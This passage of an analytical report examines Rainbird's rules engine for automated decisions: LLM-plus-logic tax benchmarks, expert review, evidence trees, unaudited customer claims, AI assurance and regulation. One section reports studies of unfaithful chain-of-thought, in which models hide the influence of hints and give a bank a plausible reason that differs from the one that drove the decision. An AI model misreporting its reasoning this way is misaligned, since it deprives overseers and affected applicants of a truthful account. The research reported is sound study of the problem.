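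Rainbird lists Co-Author, /interact and /explain as open beta releases and the Claude skill as a pilot, and its usual service guarantees do not cover them. A customer can avoid all four by having experts write the rules, taking facts from forms and databases, and using fixed explanations. The promise of no hallucination then holds in full, but the customer has to do the manual work that these newer tools are meant to save.

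### Tests of language models combined with rules

The closest independent test of Rainbird's design is *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025), which used 100 invented cases and nine edited sections of the US tax code. Its symbolic engine ran Prolog, a programming language that, like Rainbird, uses backward chaining. An answer counted as right only if it gave the correct tax to the nearest dollar.

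The researchers also estimated what errors would cost a company that filed returns this way and took responsibility for them. The estimate included any overpaid tax, a 20% penalty on large underpayments, and $270, the average American's cost of filing, for each case the system could not answer.

| How GPT-5 was used | Right | Wrong | No answer | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It calculated the tax itself | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299 |
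| It wrote the rules and facts, and the engine calculated | 53 | 13 | 34 | $123 |
| It wrote only the facts, and the engine used rules written by people | 86 | 9 | 5 | $16 |

When GPT-5 wrote both the rules and the facts, the engine made its answers only slightly more reliable. About 20% of the answers it gave were wrong, compared with 24% when GPT-5 worked alone. Most of the saving came from cases where the program failed to run, because a refusal costs less than a large mistake. OpenAI's o3, by contrast, improved from 56 right answers to 75 when it wrote a program for the engine.

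Human-written rules made the biggest difference for GPT-5, which in this version also saw five similar cases that people had already translated. The dataset's own rules and facts solve every case, so the remaining 14 failures must come from how GPT-5 translated the cases into facts. Rainbird's /interact does the same job, and real customer letters would be harder to read than these cases, which the dataset's creators wrote to be unambiguous.

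Kordjamshidi and colleagues repeated the version with human-written rules on newer models. With the engine, GPT-5.2 improved from 73% to 88% on tax calculations, but GPT-5.1 improved only from 82% to 83%. The engine made results worse on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a section of the tax code applied to someone. Gemini 3 Pro scored 95% alone and 87% with the engine. Such questions often need little calculation, so the engine helps less, and the model can still make mistakes when it translates the case.

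The engine helped more when the researchers changed the figures in the cases and the law. GPT-5.2's score fell from 73% to 62% when it calculated alone, but only from 88% to 85% with the engine. One reason may be that models remembered parts of the original dataset from training. The comparison favours the engine somewhat, because the researchers used the coded rules to work out the correct answers, so any mismatch between the code and the written law would have counted against the models that read only the text. But the result is good news for a company like Rainbird, whose customers need policy changes applied straight away.

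A knowledge graph helps much less if an LLM still gives the answer. *Knowledge Graph Representations for LLM-Based Policy Compliance Reasoning* (Baldwin and Ghanavati, 2026) tested five models on 42 questions about AI regulations and standards. Giving the models information from a graph raised their average scores by 0.17 to 0.55 points on a five-point scale, as judged by another LLM. *RAGulating Compliance* (Agarwal, Jomraj and colleagues, 2025) found almost no difference on questions about US federal regulations, with an average accuracy of 4.71 out of 5 without the graph's facts and 4.73 with them. These systems use the graph as reference material for an LLM, so their results are not evidence about Rainbird's engine.

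### Amazon's checks

Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, the guardrail that Duez criticised, test an LLM's answer against a version of the customer's policy written in formal logic. Cook points out that such a tool can report that the result is unknown when it cannot prove an answer valid, and can often show which rules conflict.

PYMNTS's *Startup Brings Mathematical Precision to Amazon’s Gen AI* reports Amazon's claim that the feature can identify correct responses with "up to 99% accuracy". That figure describes how well the checker judges answers, not how often the LLM's answers are correct, and "up to" suggests a best result rather than an average.

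If the checker is right about 990 of 1,000 answers, the other ten could be correct answers it blocked or false ones it let through, and a bank would worry far more about the false ones. If the logical version of the policy contains the "over 18" mistake, the checker will also approve answers that repeat it. Amazon has at least published a figure, whereas Rainbird's documentation for /interact gives no measure of how accurately the tool reads text.

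### Who checks the machine's draft

Rainbird relies on experts to catch mistakes in machine-drafted rules, but elsewhere it argues that human review doesn't work. Duez writes in *Beyond Probability* that people check an AI system less carefully the more reliable it seems. On its website, the company argues that adding human reviewers doesn't fix generative AI, because they tend to accept whatever the machine shows them. On the same page, it says that Rainbird drafts the knowledge graph and "your experts verify it". An expert who has just read 300 sensible rules may well approve the next one without checking it carefully.

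Rainbird could reply that reviewing a set of rules once is easier than reviewing every decision. The expert can take time over each rule, run tests and fix mistakes before they affect any customer. Simpson and colleagues defend their similar product this way, saying it moves the uncertainty into the rules, where people can examine it. This is a good reply, and it explains why a company might sensibly trust an expert to review 351 mortgage rules but not thousands of LLM-written mortgage decisions.

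But the reply depends on the tests, and in the Claude skill the same model writes both the rules and the tests. If Claude reads "18 or over" as "over 18", it may write a test that requires the engine to refuse an 18-year-old, and the wrong rule would then pass. Asking the model twice does not solve the problem either. Jurayj and colleagues tested GPT-5 with the human-written tax rules and accepted an answer only when two separate attempts agreed. Wrong answers fell from nine to six, and in those six cases both attempts gave the same wrong answer.

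Bae's Korean study shows that testing programs against a reading of the rules that they share can overstate their accuracy. When given the right provisions, programs written by Gemini 3.8 Flash agreed with Bae's own version of the rules 98.9% of the time, but with what companies had reported only 89.0% of the time. Bae's own rules did hardly better, matching the companies' reports 89.1% of the time. Some companies may have reported their status wrongly, and Bae's rules left out an ownership requirement for lack of data. But tests based only on Bae's reading would not have revealed the gap.

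Rainbird's version history lets a customer restore an earlier graph after someone finds a mistake, but it does not help find the mistake. To find mistakes, an expert could use the written policy to work out the right answers to a set of test cases before seeing the machine's draft, including cases at every limit, such as an applicant who turned 18 that day. The customer could add cases that its staff decided before the graph existed, after checking that those decisions were right. The Claude skill's own tests would still be useful for detecting accidental changes later.

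## Explanation, customer results and assurance

If reviewers miss a wrong rule, someone may still find it later in the evidence tree, the record that comes with every decision, which Rainbird calls a "regulator-ready receipt". The company also advertises its security credentials and results from large customers, but a bank will learn much less from those about whether the engine's decisions are right.

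### What an evidence tree shows

In the sample mortgage case, the tree for application APP-3003 links the approval step by step to the seven assessments that Acme, the example lender, requires. They cover income, spending, affordability at a higher "stressed" interest rate, the property's value, credit history, the source of the deposit, and the length of the loan in relation to retirement. According to a summary line, the engine made no calls to an LLM.

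Rainbird's *The Evidence Tree (v1)* explains how a user explores such a record. Each fact has a card showing its certainty and source. If a rule produced the fact, the user can open a card for each of the rule's conditions. The chain ends at a fact that no rule produced, such as a user's answer or an entry from a database.

Suppose Acme refuses another applicant because her income would not cover the payments at an interest rate of 8%. The tree can show exactly which rule and which income figure led to the refusal. Rainbird's design does well at providing this faithful trace of the computation. But the applicant may ask why Acme tests at 8%, when she would have passed at 7%. The tree can show only that Acme's policy sets the rate, so somebody at Acme would have to justify it, for example with data on past defaults. She may also dispute the income figure. If the payroll database left out her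 overtime, the tree will accurately show the figure the engine used, but that figure will be too low.

Rainbird's *Computable Policy* describes a service that links its conclusions to the source documents, so a reviewer can check whether Acme's written policy says 8%. That check would catch an LLM's error in drafting the rules, but not a bad policy, such as the income averaging in Robodebt.

The facts are harder to check. When another program sends a fact to the engine, the card lists its source as "inject", whether the program copied the income from a payroll system or had an LLM read it from a scanned payslip. The count of "0 LLM calls" in the mortgage case likewise covers only the engine's reasoning, not any earlier reading of documents. To investigate mistakes, a lender would therefore need to keep the payslip and a note of who or what read it, alongside the tree.

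The tree also leaves out anything the engine did not need to examine. If a rule accepts either a high income or large savings, and the income is high enough, the engine may never check the savings. This is correct for a trace, but it limits what an auditor can learn from old cases about how a different rule would have worked.

Rainbird's documentation says these displays are mainly for the people who write the rules, despite the "regulator-ready" label. Showing the evidence to customers "tends to require a custom solution". The tree may also contain personal data, so Rainbird protects it with an encryption key by default.

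### Can a language model explain itself?

An LLM can also give reasons for a decision, and these may be easier to read than an evidence tree. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, but that text may not reflect what produced the answer.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested this on 12 reasoning models with 498 multiple-choice questions. He added hints to the questions, such as a suggestion that the user favoured one answer, and picked out the cases where the hint changed the model's choice. The models acknowledged the hint's influence in between 39.7% and 89.9% of those cases, depending on the model. A simpler keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their final answers. In lending, a model might approve a loan because a broker remarked that "this one should be fine", then give the bank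 the applicant's steady income as the reason.

Young's exact percentages depend on how he decides what counts as an acknowledgement. When he applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. All three rates also come from cases with artificial hints, and a model may behave differently without them.

In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of each reasoning step without using hints. They cut off a model's reasoning after each step, let the model finish 50 times from that point, and counted how often it reached its original answer. In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error. The first remark had no effect, but the second, which was very similar, led the model to find a mistake and raised the chance of its final answer from about 52% to 94%. Other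 LLMs that read the reasoning identified the important steps better than a simple baseline, but far from perfectly. The experiments used fairly small models and mostly mathematics problems, so they are weak evidence of how large the gap between a step's apparent and actual importance would be for a lending decision.

Some researchers look for the missing information inside the model. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) compares the written reasoning with the model's internal states and finds the clearest difference between faithful and unfaithful reasoning near the middle layers, late in the reasoning. This might one day help flag doubtful explanations, but it would not give a bank a list of reasons for a refusal.

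Rainbird's engine has an advantage in explaining decisions because the steps in its tree are the steps that produced the decision, whereas an LLM's explanation is separate text that may not match how it reached its answer. Other rules engines can share this advantage, since it comes from running explicit rules. As Young notes, earlier researchers got the same benefit by having an LLM translate a question into a program and then running the program, but this works only for questions that people can express as code. A lender loses part of the advantage if it sends applicants an LLM's summary of the tree.

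### The customer results

A faithful trace is of little use to a business if the decisions are poor, so the results from Rainbird's customers should be important evidence. Rainbird presents four of them on its homepage as "Audited results", and *The Decision Layer* calls them "audited production outcomes". Neither names an auditor. EY and BDO are audit firms, but they appear here as satisfied customers. Rainbird's *AI decision automation for work that must be right* lists "verifiable evidence, no spin" among the company's values, and naming the auditor would be an easy way to meet that standard.

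In Rainbird's *Customer proof for AI Decision Automation*, the EY partner Matt Whalley says that data-privacy assessments that took several months now take around 15 minutes, and that Rainbird took 12 months off the time needed to build the tool. The same figures appear in Rainbird's *Data Permissions Navigation for a multi-award-winning global risk team*, a case study that does not name the customer but is probably about EY. There, however, the task that fell from two or three months to 15 minutes is forecasting "access to mid-market opportunities", which sounds more like sales than privacy. On its page for what appears to be the same tool, EY promises "stop/go/consult" guidance on the use of data within seconds, but does not mention Rainbird or compare the tool with the old process. None of these accounts gives an error rate, so a reader cannot tell how often the tool approves a use of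 data that a privacy lawyer would reject.

BDO's tool compares a company's claim for research and development tax relief with claims by similar companies and rates its risks. Dan Francis, BDO's innovation director, says it cut the work from "up to five hours" to a few seconds. Rainbird's homepage omits "up to" from a headline figure but quotes Francis in full further down. Rainbird's *R&D Tax Credit Decisioning* puts the saving at half a working day or more per assessment, which is roughly consistent. BDO's *R&D Benchmarking Toolkit*, the page where BDO sells the resulting report for £500 plus VAT, gives no times and does not name Rainbird. Nobody has published an error rate for this tool either, even though a client might change its tax claim because of the report.

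A second BDO project, Sustainability Compass, has better figures. It tells auditors which climate-reporting rules apply to a client, and it replaced several separate decision trees in December 2024. Rainbird's *BDO* gives BDO's estimate that the tool frees about 5,200 chargeable hours a year, worth roughly £1.2 million. BDO gains that money, about £230 an hour, only if its auditors fill the time with paid work. There is a right answer about which rules apply to each client, so BDO's specialists could measure the tool's accuracy by checking a sample, but Rainbird reports no such check.

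Rainbird's homepage says that the law firm DAC Beachcroft (DACB) uncovered "800% more fraud, 500% faster". This contradicts Rainbird's own case study, *DACB*, which says that fraud detection rose by 500% and daily capacity by 800%, to more than 50,000 cases. Brian Pearse, a chief operations officer at DACB, also says that fraud detection rose by 500%. Rainbird seems to have swapped the two numbers, and the mistake also appears in *The Decision Layer*.

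Even the 500% is hard to interpret, because Rainbird bases it on the largest data set from a DACB client and doesn't give the number of frauds found before or after. The firm also went from 13 data points per claim to over 42 and, at the same time, began applying its experts' reasoning to every claim. Previously, the experts had reviewed only the 3% or so that an overnight process flagged. The extra data and wider coverage might explain much of the increase.

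The case study also does not make clear whether "detection" means proven fraud or suspicion. An insurer can flag more claims by lowering its threshold, but this delays payments to honest people. To judge the system, DACB's clients would need to know how many flagged claims proved fraudulent, and how many frauds turned up in a sample of claims the system had cleared.

Klick, a marketing company for the life sciences industry, has published the fullest account by a Rainbird customer. Its product Klick Guardrail checks claims in pharmaceutical advertising, and Rainbird says its own engine judges whether a claim is likely to win approval. Klick's *From Review Complexity to Predictable Approval* reports that one unnamed client cut its average medical, legal and regulatory review by 16 days, raised first-round approvals by 12% and saved 11% in costs by avoiding rework. Klick says Guardrail has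 helped more than 30 clients, but these figures come from only one.

Klick does not say how long the client's reviews took before the 16-day cut, which would be 76% of a 21-day review but only 27% of a 60-day one. Klick's *From Checkpoint to Input* (2026) quotes industry averages between about 15 and 24 days. The 12% rise in first-round approvals could be relative or in percentage points. Starting from the 74% rate that Klick quotes for the industry, it would bring approvals to 83% in the first case and 86% in the second.

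Klick's article suggests another cause for the improvement. The agency brings in its regulatory experts before creative work starts, and it reports a rejection rate of 12% or less across about 40,000 of its own submissions between 2020 and January 2026, against an industry rate of at least 26%. Klick (2025) described Guardrail in November 2025 as still in pilot programmes and internal use, so that record mostly reflects how the agency works. Rainbird itself attributes the client's gain to checking claims earlier, and a human expert with a checklist might have achieved part of that gain.

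Alf Whitehead, the Klick executive who co-wrote the article, says that his team found LLMs inadequate on their own and that Rainbird added consistency and explainability. His account is useful because he has built a product, Guardrail, on the engine. But Klick sells Guardrail and has not published how often it approves a claim that a regulator would reject.

Nobody appears to have published an independent evaluation of the accuracy of Rainbird's decisions. The tax study by Jurayj and colleagues supports the general design, but it tested a different engine. The customer results make it plausible that Rainbird saves experts a lot of time, but they are much weaker evidence that its decisions are correct.

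### Security credentials and AI assurance

Rainbird is certified to ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and describes itself as compliant with HIPAA, the US law on the privacy and security of health information. Both are relevant to customers that send Rainbird medical or financial records. Neither involves checking whether a rule is right, such as whether a lender's rule wrongly refuses every 18-year-old applicant.

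Checking a system's behaviour is part of AI assurance, which Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) is trying to turn into a profession. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) defines assurance as ways to "measure, evaluate and communicate" whether an AI system is trustworthy. Developers and customers can do this themselves, but DSIT sees a special role for outside firms that can verify claims independently.

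Measuring Rainbird's mortgage model might mean running several thousand past applications through the engine and comparing its answers with those of experienced underwriters. An evaluator would then decide whether the errors were acceptable and whether they fell more heavily on some groups of applicants. Communicating would mean reporting the method and error rates to the lender. The evidence tree would help explain individual errors but could not replace the comparison with underwriters.

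According to DSIT, assurance firms often struggle to get information about the systems they examine because developers worry about commercial secrets. Rainbird has an advantage here because its customers own their models, which are readable, so an assessor could inspect the rules directly without probing a neural network. Rainbird's *Make your enterprise policies computable* also offers to test an encoded policy against the customer's "own known truths". That is a sensible start, and it would amount to third-party assurance if an outside firm chose the cases and published the results.

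A buyer can't yet ask for an official certificate. DSIT considered certifying assurance processes and accrediting assurance firms, but decided that the market was too young and that it should build up the profession first. Its plans did not include certifying AI products. techUK's *One year on* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a consortium led by BCS, the professional body for IT, was still working on a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework. The National Physical Laboratory leads a new Centre for AI Measurement, which aims to make the results of different assurance providers comparable.

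DSIT also keeps a public portfolio of assurance case studies. *Document type*, a technical index page on GOV.UK, lists ten of the 75 entries as examples, none of them from Rainbird. Rainbird could be among the other 65, but this would not matter much, because DSIT's *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques* states that inclusion is not a government endorsement.

### What the law requires

Rainbird describes its outputs as "admissible by construction" and says a proof tree, its other name for an evidence tree, meets the standard regulators expect. No design can guarantee this, because the legal duties depend on what the customer uses the engine for and how.

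Rainbird's rule-based engine very probably counts as an "AI system" under the European Union's AI Act, which covers systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 include systems that reason from knowledge encoded by experts. They mention "chaining" as one method and early expert systems for medical diagnosis as an example, which describes MYCIN almost exactly. A bank whose experts wrote every rule might seek an exemption under the Act's preamble, which excludes systems that only follow rules "defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". That argument is even weaker when an LLM drafts the rules.

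Most of the Act's requirements apply only to uses it lists as high-risk. These include assessing individuals' creditworthiness, and assessing risks and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. A mortgage model like Acme's would count as high-risk if the lender operated in the EU, but a decision on Ben's water damage claim would not. The duties for high-risk uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 the EU's Parliament and Council agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027.

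Once the duties apply, an evidence tree will help with record-keeping and human oversight. The Act also requires the system to be appropriately accurate and its instructions to state how accurate it is, which can't be determined from a trace of one decision. The bank might be responsible for meeting these requirements if it builds the mortgage model and puts it into service under its own name.

People in the EU already have a right to an explanation under data protection law. A mobile phone company refused an Austrian woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check, and in February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to learn which of her data the system had used and how. The court also held that the explanation must be concise and intelligible, which rules out both a complex formula and a detailed description of every step. A lender that sent an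 applicant only the full evidence tree could fail this test. The court suggested that it might be enough to show how different personal data would have changed the result. Rainbird advertises that its engine "flags what would change the result", which could make such an explanation fairly easy to produce.

In the United States, lenders must give rejected applicants the specific main reasons for the refusal, and these must be the factors the lender actually considered. A faithful trace is valuable because giving an applicant a reason that an LLM invented could break the law. But lenders can't just cite their internal policy. A lender that told an applicant they "breached a policy rule" would also have to state the problem, such as too little income for the size of the loan.

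The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows more automated decisions in Britain than before. When an organisation makes a significant decision without meaningful human involvement, it must tell the person affected and let them respond, contest the decision and have a human intervene. An evidence tree would help the reviewer find the disputed rule, but the reviewer would still need the authority to overturn the result and access to evidence outside the tree.

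The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, expects organisations to explain more than the reasons for a decision. The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* distinguishes explanations of a particular outcome from explanations of how an organisation designed and governs its system. Its six main types include the rationale for a decision, which a tree explains best, as well as who is responsible and what the organisation has done about fairness and performance. The ICO's *Task 3* advises organisations to explain readable models by examining their logic directly, while explanations of "black box" systems need extra tools whose reliability somebody must check. That guidance favours Rainbird's approach, but the other kinds of explanation are still needed.

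The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British lenders, said in September 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI. It relies on existing ones, including the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and monitor whether they do. In January 2026 a committee of MPs asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of 2026 on how those rules apply to AI and how much assurance senior managers should obtain.

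The FCA's existing mortgage rules require a lender to obtain evidence of the income it relies on, and the lender may not simply accept the applicant's word for it. Rainbird's sample tree includes the line "Income assessed and evidenced", which would help a lender show that the check took place, although an FCA supervisor could still ask to see the payslips.
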